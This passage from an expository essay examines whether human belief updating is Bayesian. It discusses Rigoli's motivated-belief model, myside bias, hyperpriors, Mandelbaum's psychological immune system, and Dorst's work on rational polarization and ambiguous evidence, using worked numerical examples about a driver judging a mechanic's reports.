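None of these models accounts for what a person wants to be true. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, adds this by dividing belief formation into two unconscious steps. First, the brain calculates a posterior by Bayes' rule. Then it works out how valuable it would be to accept each hypothesis if it were true and if it were false. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if God exists.

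The model could explain how Ines dismisses bad news about her brakes. Suppose that after the mechanic's report, her unconscious credence that the pads are worn is 0.77, as it should be, and that her brain assigns these values:

| | If the pads are worn | If the pads are fine |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts that they are worn | 5 | 0 |
| She accepts that they are fine | 4 | 10 |

Accepting that the pads are worn has an expected value of 3.9, and accepting that they are fine has one of 5.4, so she consciously believes that they are fine. If the thought of driving on bad brakes terrified her, so that the 4 became −10, the second value would fall to −5.5 and she would believe the mechanic. The first step follows Bayes' rule exactly, but she departs from it when she adopts a belief that doesn't match the posterior.

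Rigoli contrasts this model with ones in which a wish raises the prior of a pleasant hypothesis. Suppose Ines's brother promises her $500 if the brake pads turn out to be fine, whatever she believes. If wishes raise priors, the promise should make her more confident in her brakes. In Rigoli's model it shouldn't, because a payoff affects her belief only if it depends on what she believes, and the promise adds the same amount to both numbers in the right-hand column.

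Rigoli did no new experiments but considers existing evidence more favourable to his model. Studies of whether people overestimate the chance of good outcomes have had mixed results. In a 2009 study by Adam Harris and colleagues, participants estimated how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their answer by building a fence. According to Rigoli, underestimating the danger could then do more harm, so people believed the danger was greater. But they might have exaggerated their answers, without believing them, to make sure the father built the fence. The small effect of higher pay in Qiao's urn experiment fits Rigoli's model less well than it fits the idea that a wish raises the prior.

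The model is also very flexible. Rigoli explains confirmation bias by adding a bonus for keeping an old belief, and backfire by adding a penalty for agreeing with someone the person dislikes. He suggests that backfire is inconceivable without motivation, but believing that a source is anti-reliable can also produce it. If researchers can choose the bonuses and penalties after seeing what people believe, the model can fit almost any belief. To test it, they would have to measure or assign the bonuses and penalties beforehand. The model would fail the test if changing the penalty for holding a belief did not change people's private judgments, such as those they bet on in secret.

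### When a hyperprior only renames a bias

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, show how easily a bias can be redescribed as Bayesian reasoning. They model people who overrate arguments for what they already believe. In effect, a person with credence b in a claim multiplies the true likelihood ratio of each argument by

(bᵞ + (1 − b)ᵞ) / (2 × (1 − b)ᵞ)

where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and sets how much her opinion distorts her judgment. Someone with credence 0.50 is unbiased. If γ is 0.5, the factor is 1.5 for a believer at 0.80 and 0.75 for a doubter at 0.20. A completely irrelevant argument would therefore raise the believer to 0.86 and lower the doubter to 0.16.

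To justify the biased formula, Baccini and Hartmann suggest that a person who hears an argument also learns whether the claim fits her background beliefs, and that a good fit is evidence for the claim. With suitable probabilities, conditionalizing on both the argument and the fit gives exactly the same result as the biased formula. They conclude that the bias has a rational explanation under certain conditions.

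But her background beliefs probably helped to determine her prior, as Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge. Unless she learns something new about the fit from the argument, she is counting those beliefs twice, like the woman with the phobia. Her reasoning is then no better, even though the extra evidence makes the formula Bayesian.

A hyperprior can rename a bias in the same way. If Ines ignores every mechanic who says she needs an expensive repair, a researcher can always say that she has a strong prior that such mechanics lie. This explains nothing unless the same suspicion also accounts for her response to other messages, as Noor and Yang's model requires. A researcher could also test the explanation by asking for her opinion of mechanics before she hears any news, or by changing that opinion with the mechanics' records, and then checking whether she responds to the next report as predicted.

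Even a hyperprior that passes these tests may be mistaken. The driver with the oversensitive warning light believes that the light is accurate, which explains her behaviour, but her belief is false. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that psychologists usually define bias as a departure from some model of rational updating, so the same behaviour can count as biased under one model and rational under another. It is clearer to say separately whether a person updates consistently, whether her beliefs about her sources are accurate, and whether she formed those beliefs because of what she wanted.

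### A hyperprior about one's own bias

A person who knows about these biases may wonder whether she has them. She can treat her own reactions as reports from a source that isn't fully reliable. Suppose Ines's credence that her brake pads are worn has just risen to 0.77 because of the mechanic's report. Then she sees the bill and gets a strong feeling that he is lying.

If she judges mechanics fairly, she would get this feeling with probability 0.1 when the pads are worn and 0.4 when they are fine. If she is biased, the bill would give her the feeling with probability 0.8 whether or not the pads are worn. The table shows what she should believe after having the feeling.

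| Credence that she is biased, before the feeling | Credence that the pads are worn, after it | Credence that she is biased, after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1 |

If she gives herself an even chance of being biased, the feeling is mostly evidence about her rather than the mechanic. She shouldn't ignore it entirely, because she might have noticed something real. But she can't justify staying at 0.30, the credence she had before he spoke.

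To correct for her bias, Ines needs an opinion about its direction as well as its size. If she only thinks her judgments are noisy, she should treat them as less precise, which moves her towards what she would have believed without them. If she thinks she discounts expensive news in particular, she should adjust her beliefs towards the expensive conclusion. If she can predict that she will still underestimate the danger after this adjustment, she should adjust further now, or her beliefs will violate the martingale property.

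The right adjustment depends on how strong the bias is. Lange and colleagues found that letting their model gradually forget old evidence improved its accuracy when confirmation bias was strong, because forgetting offset the bias. When the bias was weak, the same amount of forgetting made the model rely too much on recent evidence. Similarly, a person who always gives extra weight to unwelcome news could become too pessimistic about subjects on which she was never biased.

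A learner's opinion of her own bias may also be biased. She could add another level to her model, a hyperprior about how well she judges her own fairness, but that hyperprior could be biased too. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels until the top one is simple enough to plausibly be innate. Even then, the learner has to start with an untested assumption.

But she can get better evidence for the levels below it. A record of past warnings would help more than introspection. Introspection is a poor source, since Olawole-Scott and Yon found that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. If Ines wrote down which warnings she dismissed, what they would have cost her and whether they proved correct, she could learn whether she treats expensive news differently, much as she might learn which garages to trust. She could also write down the evidence itself, not just her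 verdict on each piece, and then consider it all together. If Pilgrim and colleagues are right, this would keep her from forgetting that she distrusts a mechanic only because he once disagreed with her.

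## The dispute over Bayesian inference as a standard for human belief

When Ines corrects for her own bias, she assumes that Bayes' rule gives the right answer and that she tends to miss it by a predictable amount. Some critics think ordinary people don't reason in anything like a Bayesian way, and others see no reason why they should. These claims are separate, because if everyone updated as Ines does, Bayesian psychology would be wrong, but everyone might also be making a mistake.

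### Whether healthy minds are Bayesian

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Daniel Williams argued that even healthy minds don't follow Bayes' rule closely, citing backfire effects, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning. The paper criticized theories that explain delusions as the result of an otherwise Bayesian mind misjudging the precision, or reliability, of its information.

In their reply, Tappin and Gadsby argue that backfire is too rare to matter, and that most experiments on the other two either measured how people rate evidence or didn't assign motives at random. They also point out that confirmation bias often concerns what people choose to look at. Someone could seek out only agreeable articles and still update correctly on what she read. A Bayesian theory of delusions needs only the updating to be Bayesian.

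They don't conclude that people are Bayesian. They call much of the evidence "symmetrically undiagnostic", because either a Bayesian or a biased person could have produced it. To tell the two apart, they recommend measuring how sure people are of their priors and how they spread their credence over the possibilities, as well as their best guesses.

Suppose three people guess that a country has 50 murders per million people. Alma is fairly sure, with a standard deviation of 2. Ben is unsure, with a standard deviation of 10. Carla has heard two figures, 40 and 60, and thinks they are equally likely to be right. All three then read a report whose errors have a standard deviation of 5.

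| | Best guess after a report of 51 | Best guess after a report of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alma | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Ben | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Carla | 53.8 | 60.0 |

Carla's guess moves past the reported figure of 51, because 51 is closer to 60 than to 40. A researcher who recorded only best guesses would think all three had started with the same prior, and might attribute the differences to their politics.

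Williams, in *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby*, conceded that his arguments "were no good". But he thinks that whether a Bayesian model can fit the evidence is a poor test, since a model with suitable settings can fit anything. He asks instead which evidence should weaken our confidence in such models. His example is the experiment by Eil and Rao, one of those that found larger updates after good news. They measured what people believed about their own intelligence and looks, then gave them real test scores and ratings. People came close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news their beliefs had almost no relation to what the rule required. Some who had received bad news were willing to pay not to hear more.

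The payments are weaker evidence than they seem, because a Bayesian can pay to avoid painful news and still believe it when it arrives. The erratic response to bad news is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating, although several similar experiments didn't find that people favour good news.

### A psychological immune system

In *Troubles with Bayesianism*, Mandelbaum (2018) distinguishes "Imperial" Bayesians, who think all mental processes approximate Bayes' rule, from "Local" Bayesians, who think only some do. He allows that perception may be Bayesian, but denies that belief is. To support this, he looks for cases in which people update against Bayes' rule even though their minds are working properly. Occasional mistakes wouldn't be enough, since even a good reasoner can make them when tired or distracted.

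He finds two patterns. First, people cling to opinions they hardly care about. In experiments by Craig Anderson and colleagues, participants formed a view about whether risk-takers make better firefighters, sometimes just by thinking about the question. They kept that view after seeing invented data against it.

The second is that people sometimes become surer of a cherished belief after receiving evidence against it. Members of one cult gave up their jobs and savings because they expected the world to end on 21 December 1954. When it didn't, they began recruiting in earnest. Mandelbaum admits that this doesn't show what happened to their belief about the date. He relies more on Batson's experiment, in which some Christians believed a report that the New Testament was a fraud, yet became firmer in their faith.

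Mandelbaum explains both patterns with a *psychological immune system*. Evidence against a belief is unpleasant, especially if the belief is part of how people see themselves, so they adjust their beliefs to relieve the discomfort. They keep a trivial opinion because that is easier than changing it, and they reaffirm a central one because the threat is greater. This would account for a result that Jern and colleagues admit their networks can't explain. When people read arguments about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, only those with strong opinions moved further apart.

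According to Mandelbaum, no Bayesian could accept evidence against a claim and become surer of the claim. This is true if accepting the evidence means accepting that the claim is false. But a Christian could accept that the letters in Batson's story were authentic without accepting what they said about Jesus. She could then become surer of her faith if, as in the network that Jern and colleagues proposed, she thought such letters were more likely to exist if Christianity was true. A Bayesian whose faith would grow on learning that the letters were authentic must lose some of it on learning that they were forged. Researchers could test for this by telling a separate group of believers that the letters were forgeries, but Batson gave everyone the same story.

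Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, adds that Batson's few believers all came from one youth programme for schoolgirls in New Jersey, and that nobody has meaningfully replicated the result. He also argues that most research on belief contradicts the theory:

- Children can revise even their basic beliefs about how objects move.
- Facebook users who saw opposing views during the 2016 US election became less polarized.
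- When researchers paid small sums for correct answers about politics, strong partisans gave more moderate ones.

The last finding suggests that some stubborn answers express loyalty rather than belief. Mandelbaum could reply that these situations didn't threaten anyone's sense of self enough to trigger the psychological immune system. But Haydar complains that the theory doesn't specify when that happens, which makes it hard to test. Kern (2026), in *The Psychological Immune System*, doubts that such a system exists but defends the concept as a useful idealization.

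### Minds that work from samples

Haydar also argues that Mandelbaum's examples are compatible with a Bayesian mind of limited capacity. Nobody can calculate the probability of every hypothesis, so people may instead recall or imagine a few cases and estimate from those. This could explain some well-known errors. For example, people judge words ending in "ing" to be more common than words whose second-last letter is "n", although every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, so people's samples include too many of them.

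On this account, people also have to choose which evidence to sample from, and they favour evidence that has been useful before. Suppose someone starts with credence 0.50 in a claim and learns four facts that each double its odds, which raises her credence to 0.94. She then learns four more facts that each halve the odds, which should bring her back to 0.50. If she recalls all of the first four facts but only one of the last four, her credence will be 0.89. She will seem to have ignored most of the new evidence, although she updated correctly on everything she recalled.

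This explains why beliefs persist, but not why they would strengthen. Forgetting all the new evidence would leave her credence at 0.94, where it was before. For it to rise, she would have to recall supporting facts she had overlooked, perhaps because the challenge prompted her to look for them. Haydar suggests that people can accept evidence aloud without including it in what they sample, but this too would only keep their credence where it was.

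*Can resources save rationality?* (2020) objects that limited-capacity theories in general may explain why people update badly, but that it is less obvious how they explain updating in the wrong direction. Its examples are belief polarization and the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. If people expected larger objects to weigh more and that expectation influenced their perception, the larger object should feel heavier.

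Whether people are Bayesian may not be a yes-or-no question. *Integrating Heuristics and Mental Sampling in Belief Updating* describes a model in which people use a rule of thumb if they draw no mental samples, and become more accurate on average as they draw more. In a new experiment with 200 people and a reanalysis of older data, this model explained answers to a medical diagnosis problem better than purely Bayesian or purely heuristic models in most conditions.

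### Models that can fit anything

In their 2012 critique of this research, "Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience", Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complain that researchers can rescue a Bayesian model from almost any result by changing its assumptions. In one of their examples, retold by Mandelbaum, goalkeepers facing a penalty would do better to wait until the ball is kicked, but most jump early. Defenders of optimal models answered that goalkeepers also want to avoid regret, and would regret standing still more than jumping the wrong way. This may be true, but a theorist who can decide what people want after seeing how they behave can make nearly any behaviour look optimal.

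Matt Jones and Bradley Love, who criticized "Bayesian fundamentalism" in 2011, pointed out a related confusion about what Bayesian models describe. A model may describe the best solution to a problem or the steps a mind takes to solve it. If a researcher claims that a model describes the mind, and switches to claiming that it describes the best solution when the evidence goes against the first claim, no experiment can count against the model.

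The complaint is right about a single change of belief. A likelihood ratio of about 0.26 explains a fall in Ines's credence from 0.30 to 0.10 after the mechanic's report, and a ratio of 21 explains a rise to 0.90. But a Bayesian model also has to cover the reports she might have received instead. No prior and likelihoods could explain her credence falling whatever the mechanic reported, because that violates the martingale property, which requires her expected credence after the report to equal her credence before it.

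Researchers can therefore test Bayesian models by studying several possible messages and holding people's assumptions fixed across them, as Noor and Yang do with trust.

The models also need to do better than their rivals. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *I was of three minds, / Like a tree* (2011) that other kinds of learning look much like Bayesian updating. A person who repeats whatever has worked will also come to favour the better hypothesis. A rough match between people's answers and Bayes' rule is therefore weak evidence that they use it.

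Shalizi mainly discusses an argument by Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks that some of the published matches between Bayesian models and people's answers are really failures. Suppose the evidence in an experiment supports credence 0.70 that an urn is mostly red, and 70 of 100 participants say it is. Researchers have taken such results as support for a Bayesian model. But if every participant had credence 0.70 and wanted to be right, all 100 should have said "red". They would then be right 70% of the time, compared with only 58% if they each chose "red" with probability 0.70.

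Defenders can answer that each participant relied on a single sample from her credences. Mandelbaum mentions research suggesting that this can be almost as good as using the full set of credences. If so, the experiments support a sampling theory, but a theorist should predict the 70–30 split in advance rather than adopt the theory because of it.

### Opinions that drift in a foreseeable direction

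The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks people often violate the martingale property and may be right to. His paper *Rational Polarization* (2023) gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of facts about the world, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could have predicted which opinion he would form at each. Choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about the distinction. A standard Bayesian who expected to become more confident of it there would have to be more confident already.

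In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst tries to show that such violations are common. In Dorst's example, Nathan knows little about American politics and has credence 0.50 that abortion is wrong and 0.50 that guns increase safety. If he treats the two claims as independent, his credence that they are both true or both false is also 0.50. But he expects to become either a Republican who accepts both or a Democrat who rejects both. Suppose he gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.4, and would then have credence of at least 0.7 that his party is right about both claims. His expected future credence that the claims are both true or both false is then at least 0.56, which is higher than his current 0.50.

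Nathan might avoid the violation if he already suspected that a party that is right about one issue is probably right about the other. Dorst answers with a more general proof, which assumes that Nathan doesn't expect his *covariance* for the two claims to fall. Covariance is his credence that both claims are true minus the product of his credences in each, and it measures how closely he thinks the claims are linked. Dorst considers the assumption obvious, because otherwise Nathan would have to expect to discover some conflict between the claims.

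But covariance also falls when someone makes up his mind. Suppose Nathan now has credence 0.41 that both claims are true, 0.41 that both are false, and 0.09 in each of the other combinations. Later he will have credence 0.9 in each claim or 0.1 in each, and will treat them as independent. His credence that the claims are either both true or both false is 0.82 now and will be 0.82 in either case, so he satisfies the martingale property even though his covariance falls from 0.16 to 0.

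The proof therefore doesn't show that everyone like Nathan violates the property. But many newcomers to politics probably do violate it, because few can be 82% sure that two such different claims are either both true or both false.

### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst's defence of such drift depends on *ambiguous evidence*, meaning evidence that leaves a person rationally unsure how she should respond to it. In his example, Haley sees letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, and has seven seconds to decide whether they can be completed into a word. There is a word (here, "planet") if a fair coin landed heads, and none if it landed tails. When there is a word, Haley finds it half the time.

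If Haley finds a word, she knows she should be certain there is one. If she doesn't, there may be none, or she may have missed it, and a standard Bayesian would have credence 1/3 that there is a word. But Dorst thinks Haley may also pick up on subtle hints that the letters look like a word, without being sure whether she has. In his model, her credence that there is a word should be 2/3 if she missed one and 1/3 if there is none.

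| | Probability | Standard Bayesian's credence in a word | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A word she misses | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A word she finds | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average credence | | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Haley, the agent in Dorst's example, is never less accurate than the standard Bayesian, and her average Brier score, a measure of error, is half as large. Yet she can predict that her credence that there is a word will rise on average, because a word is easier to recognize than its absence. This violates the martingale property, which requires her expected future credence to equal her current one. Dorst proves that such an update can pass the usual tests of accuracy and good decision-making only when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't always be sure how to respond to it.

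*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* argues that the ambiguity disappears once we specify what Haley observes. The letters either strike her as word-like or don't, and she can have a prior for how often each impression occurs when there is a word and when there isn't. If she conditionalizes on the impression, her average credence will stay at 0.50. Dorst would object that this assumes she can always tell what impression she had. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, similarly calls it unrealistic to assume that people are perfectly sensitive to their evidence.

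A difficulty remains even if Haley can't identify her impressions. In Dorst's model, when she finds no word, the rational credence is 2/3 only if a word exists. If she noticed that her credence was 2/3, and knew it was the rational one, she could conclude that there was a word. Dorst answers that she may know her credence without knowing whether it is rational. But she could keep a record of how often there was a word when she felt 2/3 confident, and use her confidence as evidence, much as Ines can use her feeling that a mechanic is lying. The more she learned from this record, the less excuse she would have for a predictable drift.

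In a comment on the same essay, a bookmaker tries to exploit Haley with bets. With the figures above, he would pay her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 for heads, and 42 cents for the right to a ticket that pays $1 for tails, to be delivered after her search. He would spend 92 cents and be sure to collect $1. But Haley should refuse to sell the second ticket for 42 cents. It will pay out half the time, whatever she comes to believe, so it is worth 50 cents to her now.

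The bookmaker could instead wait and buy the second ticket at whatever price Haley then considers fair. He would gain 8 cents on average but lose 17 cents whenever there was no word, so this isn't a Dutch book. Dorst's guarantee against Dutch books covers only bets with terms fixed in advance. Haley might still worry that she expects to lose money by trading at her own future prices.

Dorst also ran an experiment in which some participants saw a solvable puzzle if a coin landed heads and others saw one if it landed tails. The average credence in heads was then 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Groups that received equally lopsided but unambiguous evidence, by drawing marbles from urns, diverged much less.

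This shows that people drift, but not that they drift rationally. Suppose a standard Bayesian finds half of the words that exist but thinks she finds only one in five. When she finds nothing, her credence that there is a word will be 0.44 instead of 0.33, and her average credence will be 0.58, as in Dorst's model. She drifts because she underestimates her own ability. Nobody can make that mistake about an urn whose contents they know, so the comparison with marbles doesn't rule out this explanation.

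Over many puzzles, Haley's drift becomes a serious error. If she does 1,000, she will come to expect about 583 heads, although she knew at the start that there would probably be about 500. Dorst shows that each search can still improve her expected accuracy about the coins, provided she forgets the letters afterward. But he concedes that the whole sequence fails the standard he applies to single updates, because at the start Haley wouldn't want her final self to make decisions for her. He therefore adopts a weaker standard, which requires only that each step seem worthwhile for the questions she cares about when she takes it.

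Dorst thinks political reasoning often works like this. Looking for a flaw in a study resembles looking for a word, and people find flaws more easily in studies that contradict their views. Someone who wants to be accurate may therefore do best to examine the study she disagrees with each time, even though this habit predictably makes her more extreme. He says this account fits experiments in which telling people to be unbiased didn't help, but getting them to examine both sides equally did.

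### Noticing only part of what happens

In *Ideological Bayesians* (2024), Dorst describes another way beliefs can drift, even without ambiguous evidence. In his example, half of Professor Polder's comments are aggressive and half are insightful, and the two qualities are independent. His critics always notice when a comment is aggressive. When it isn't, they notice only whether it is insightful. Their credence that a comment was aggressive therefore rises to 1 if it was and stays at 0.50 if it wasn't, for an average of 0.75. His fans do the same with insightful comments.

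| Average estimate after 100 comments | Critics | Fans | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive comments | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Insightful comments | 50 | 75 | 50 |

In Dorst's simulation, a typical critic ends up over 99% sure that more than 55 of the comments were aggressive, while a typical fan gives this a probability of about 10%, even though neither has learned anything false. He found similar results when people were only somewhat more likely to notice one quality.

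The critics make a mistake like that of the player who ignored why Bonnie lifted a particular cup. The fact that a critic is thinking about whether a comment was insightful is evidence that it wasn't aggressive. If she knew her own habits, her credence that it was aggressive would drop to 0 and the bias would disappear. By Schoenfield's rule, she should conditionalize on having learned that the comment was insightful, not just on its being insightful, so it is misleading to say that she updates perfectly.

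Dorst replies that people seldom know their own habits of attention. He presents the model as work in progress and hasn't proved that critics and fans would still disagree after comparing opinions. They might stop disagreeing, because a critic who heard a fan describe several polite comments would have reason to wonder what else she had missed.

### A standard for limited minds

The critics couldn't have paid attention to everything, and it seems unfair to call them irrational for that. Haydar appeals to *bounded rationality*, the view that we should judge people's reasoning relative to their limited time, memory and information. On this view, a person reasons well if she makes good use of her capacity, even if she doesn't reach the answer Bayes' rule would give.

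*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* takes the opposite view. It accepts that people will inevitably approximate and that their beliefs will sometimes drift predictably, but it treats the drift as a failure of rationality. The critics' estimate of 75 aggressive comments is still wrong by 25, even if the error is excusable.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because measuring how much accuracy a shortcut loses requires the ideal as a benchmark. In the urn experiment, people who relied on a single sample were right 58% of the time instead of 70%. If working out the full answer takes much longer, they may sensibly accept the loss of 12 percentage points, but they can only weigh it against the time saved if they know how often the best answer would have been right.

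Cognitive limits also excuse only the errors they cause. Ines could have kept the conditional credence she held that morning with no more effort than it took to abandon it when she saw the bill. Someone who can't remember every article she has read has a better excuse, but it doesn't cover remembering only the articles she liked.

Shalizi denies that Bayesianism is "any sort of normative ideal", but his essay is mostly about psychology and doesn't argue for this at length. He notes that conditionalizing can't produce new ideas, so it couldn't have led Ruth to think of a faulty gauge. But that is little reason to ignore the rule when someone is comparing hypotheses she has already thought of.

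### Coherent people with unreasonable priors

Even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly may have absurd beliefs. Otto visits the same garage as Ruth and Ines, and also starts with credence 0.30 that his brake pads are worn. For no reason, he is convinced that the mechanic reports worn pads with probability 0.1 if they are worn and 0.9 if they are fine. If the mechanic reports worn pads, Otto's credence that they are worn falls to 0.05, and otherwise it rises to 0.79. His credences satisfy the martingale property, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against him.

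Suppose Ruth is right that the mechanic reports worn pads with probability 0.8 when they are worn and 0.4 when they are fine, and that 30% of his customers have worn pads. The table shows how accurate each person's credence would be on average, with lower scores being better.

| | Coherent? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | 0.18 |
| Ines | No | 0.20 |
| Someone who ignores the mechanic | Yes | 0.21 |
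| Otto | Yes | 0.49 |

Ines breaks Bayes' rule and still does much better than Otto, who follows it. The accuracy arguments show only that some coherent strategy would have served Ines better than her own, not that every coherent person is more accurate than every incoherent one. Tappin and Gadsby similarly accept that a way of judging evidence can be consistent with Bayes' rule without being desirable.

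A subjective Bayesian would say that Otto is mistaken but not irrational. That seems too generous if he has ordinary evidence about mechanics and has never let it affect his opinion of this mechanic. If he did use that evidence, but interpreted it through an equally baseless theory about mechanics in general, we would have to ask whether the theory was irrational or only mistaken. Coherence can't settle this, because every level of a hierarchical model can be consistent with the others without any of them being reasonable.

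It matters a great deal whether Otto can discover his mistake. Suppose he has credence 0.99 in his own theory and 0.01 in Ruth's, and can check the pads himself after each visit. Checking twenty cars would almost always persuade him that Ruth is right. If he gives her theory no credence and considers no others, checking a thousand cars would not change his mind, and he would still be coherent.
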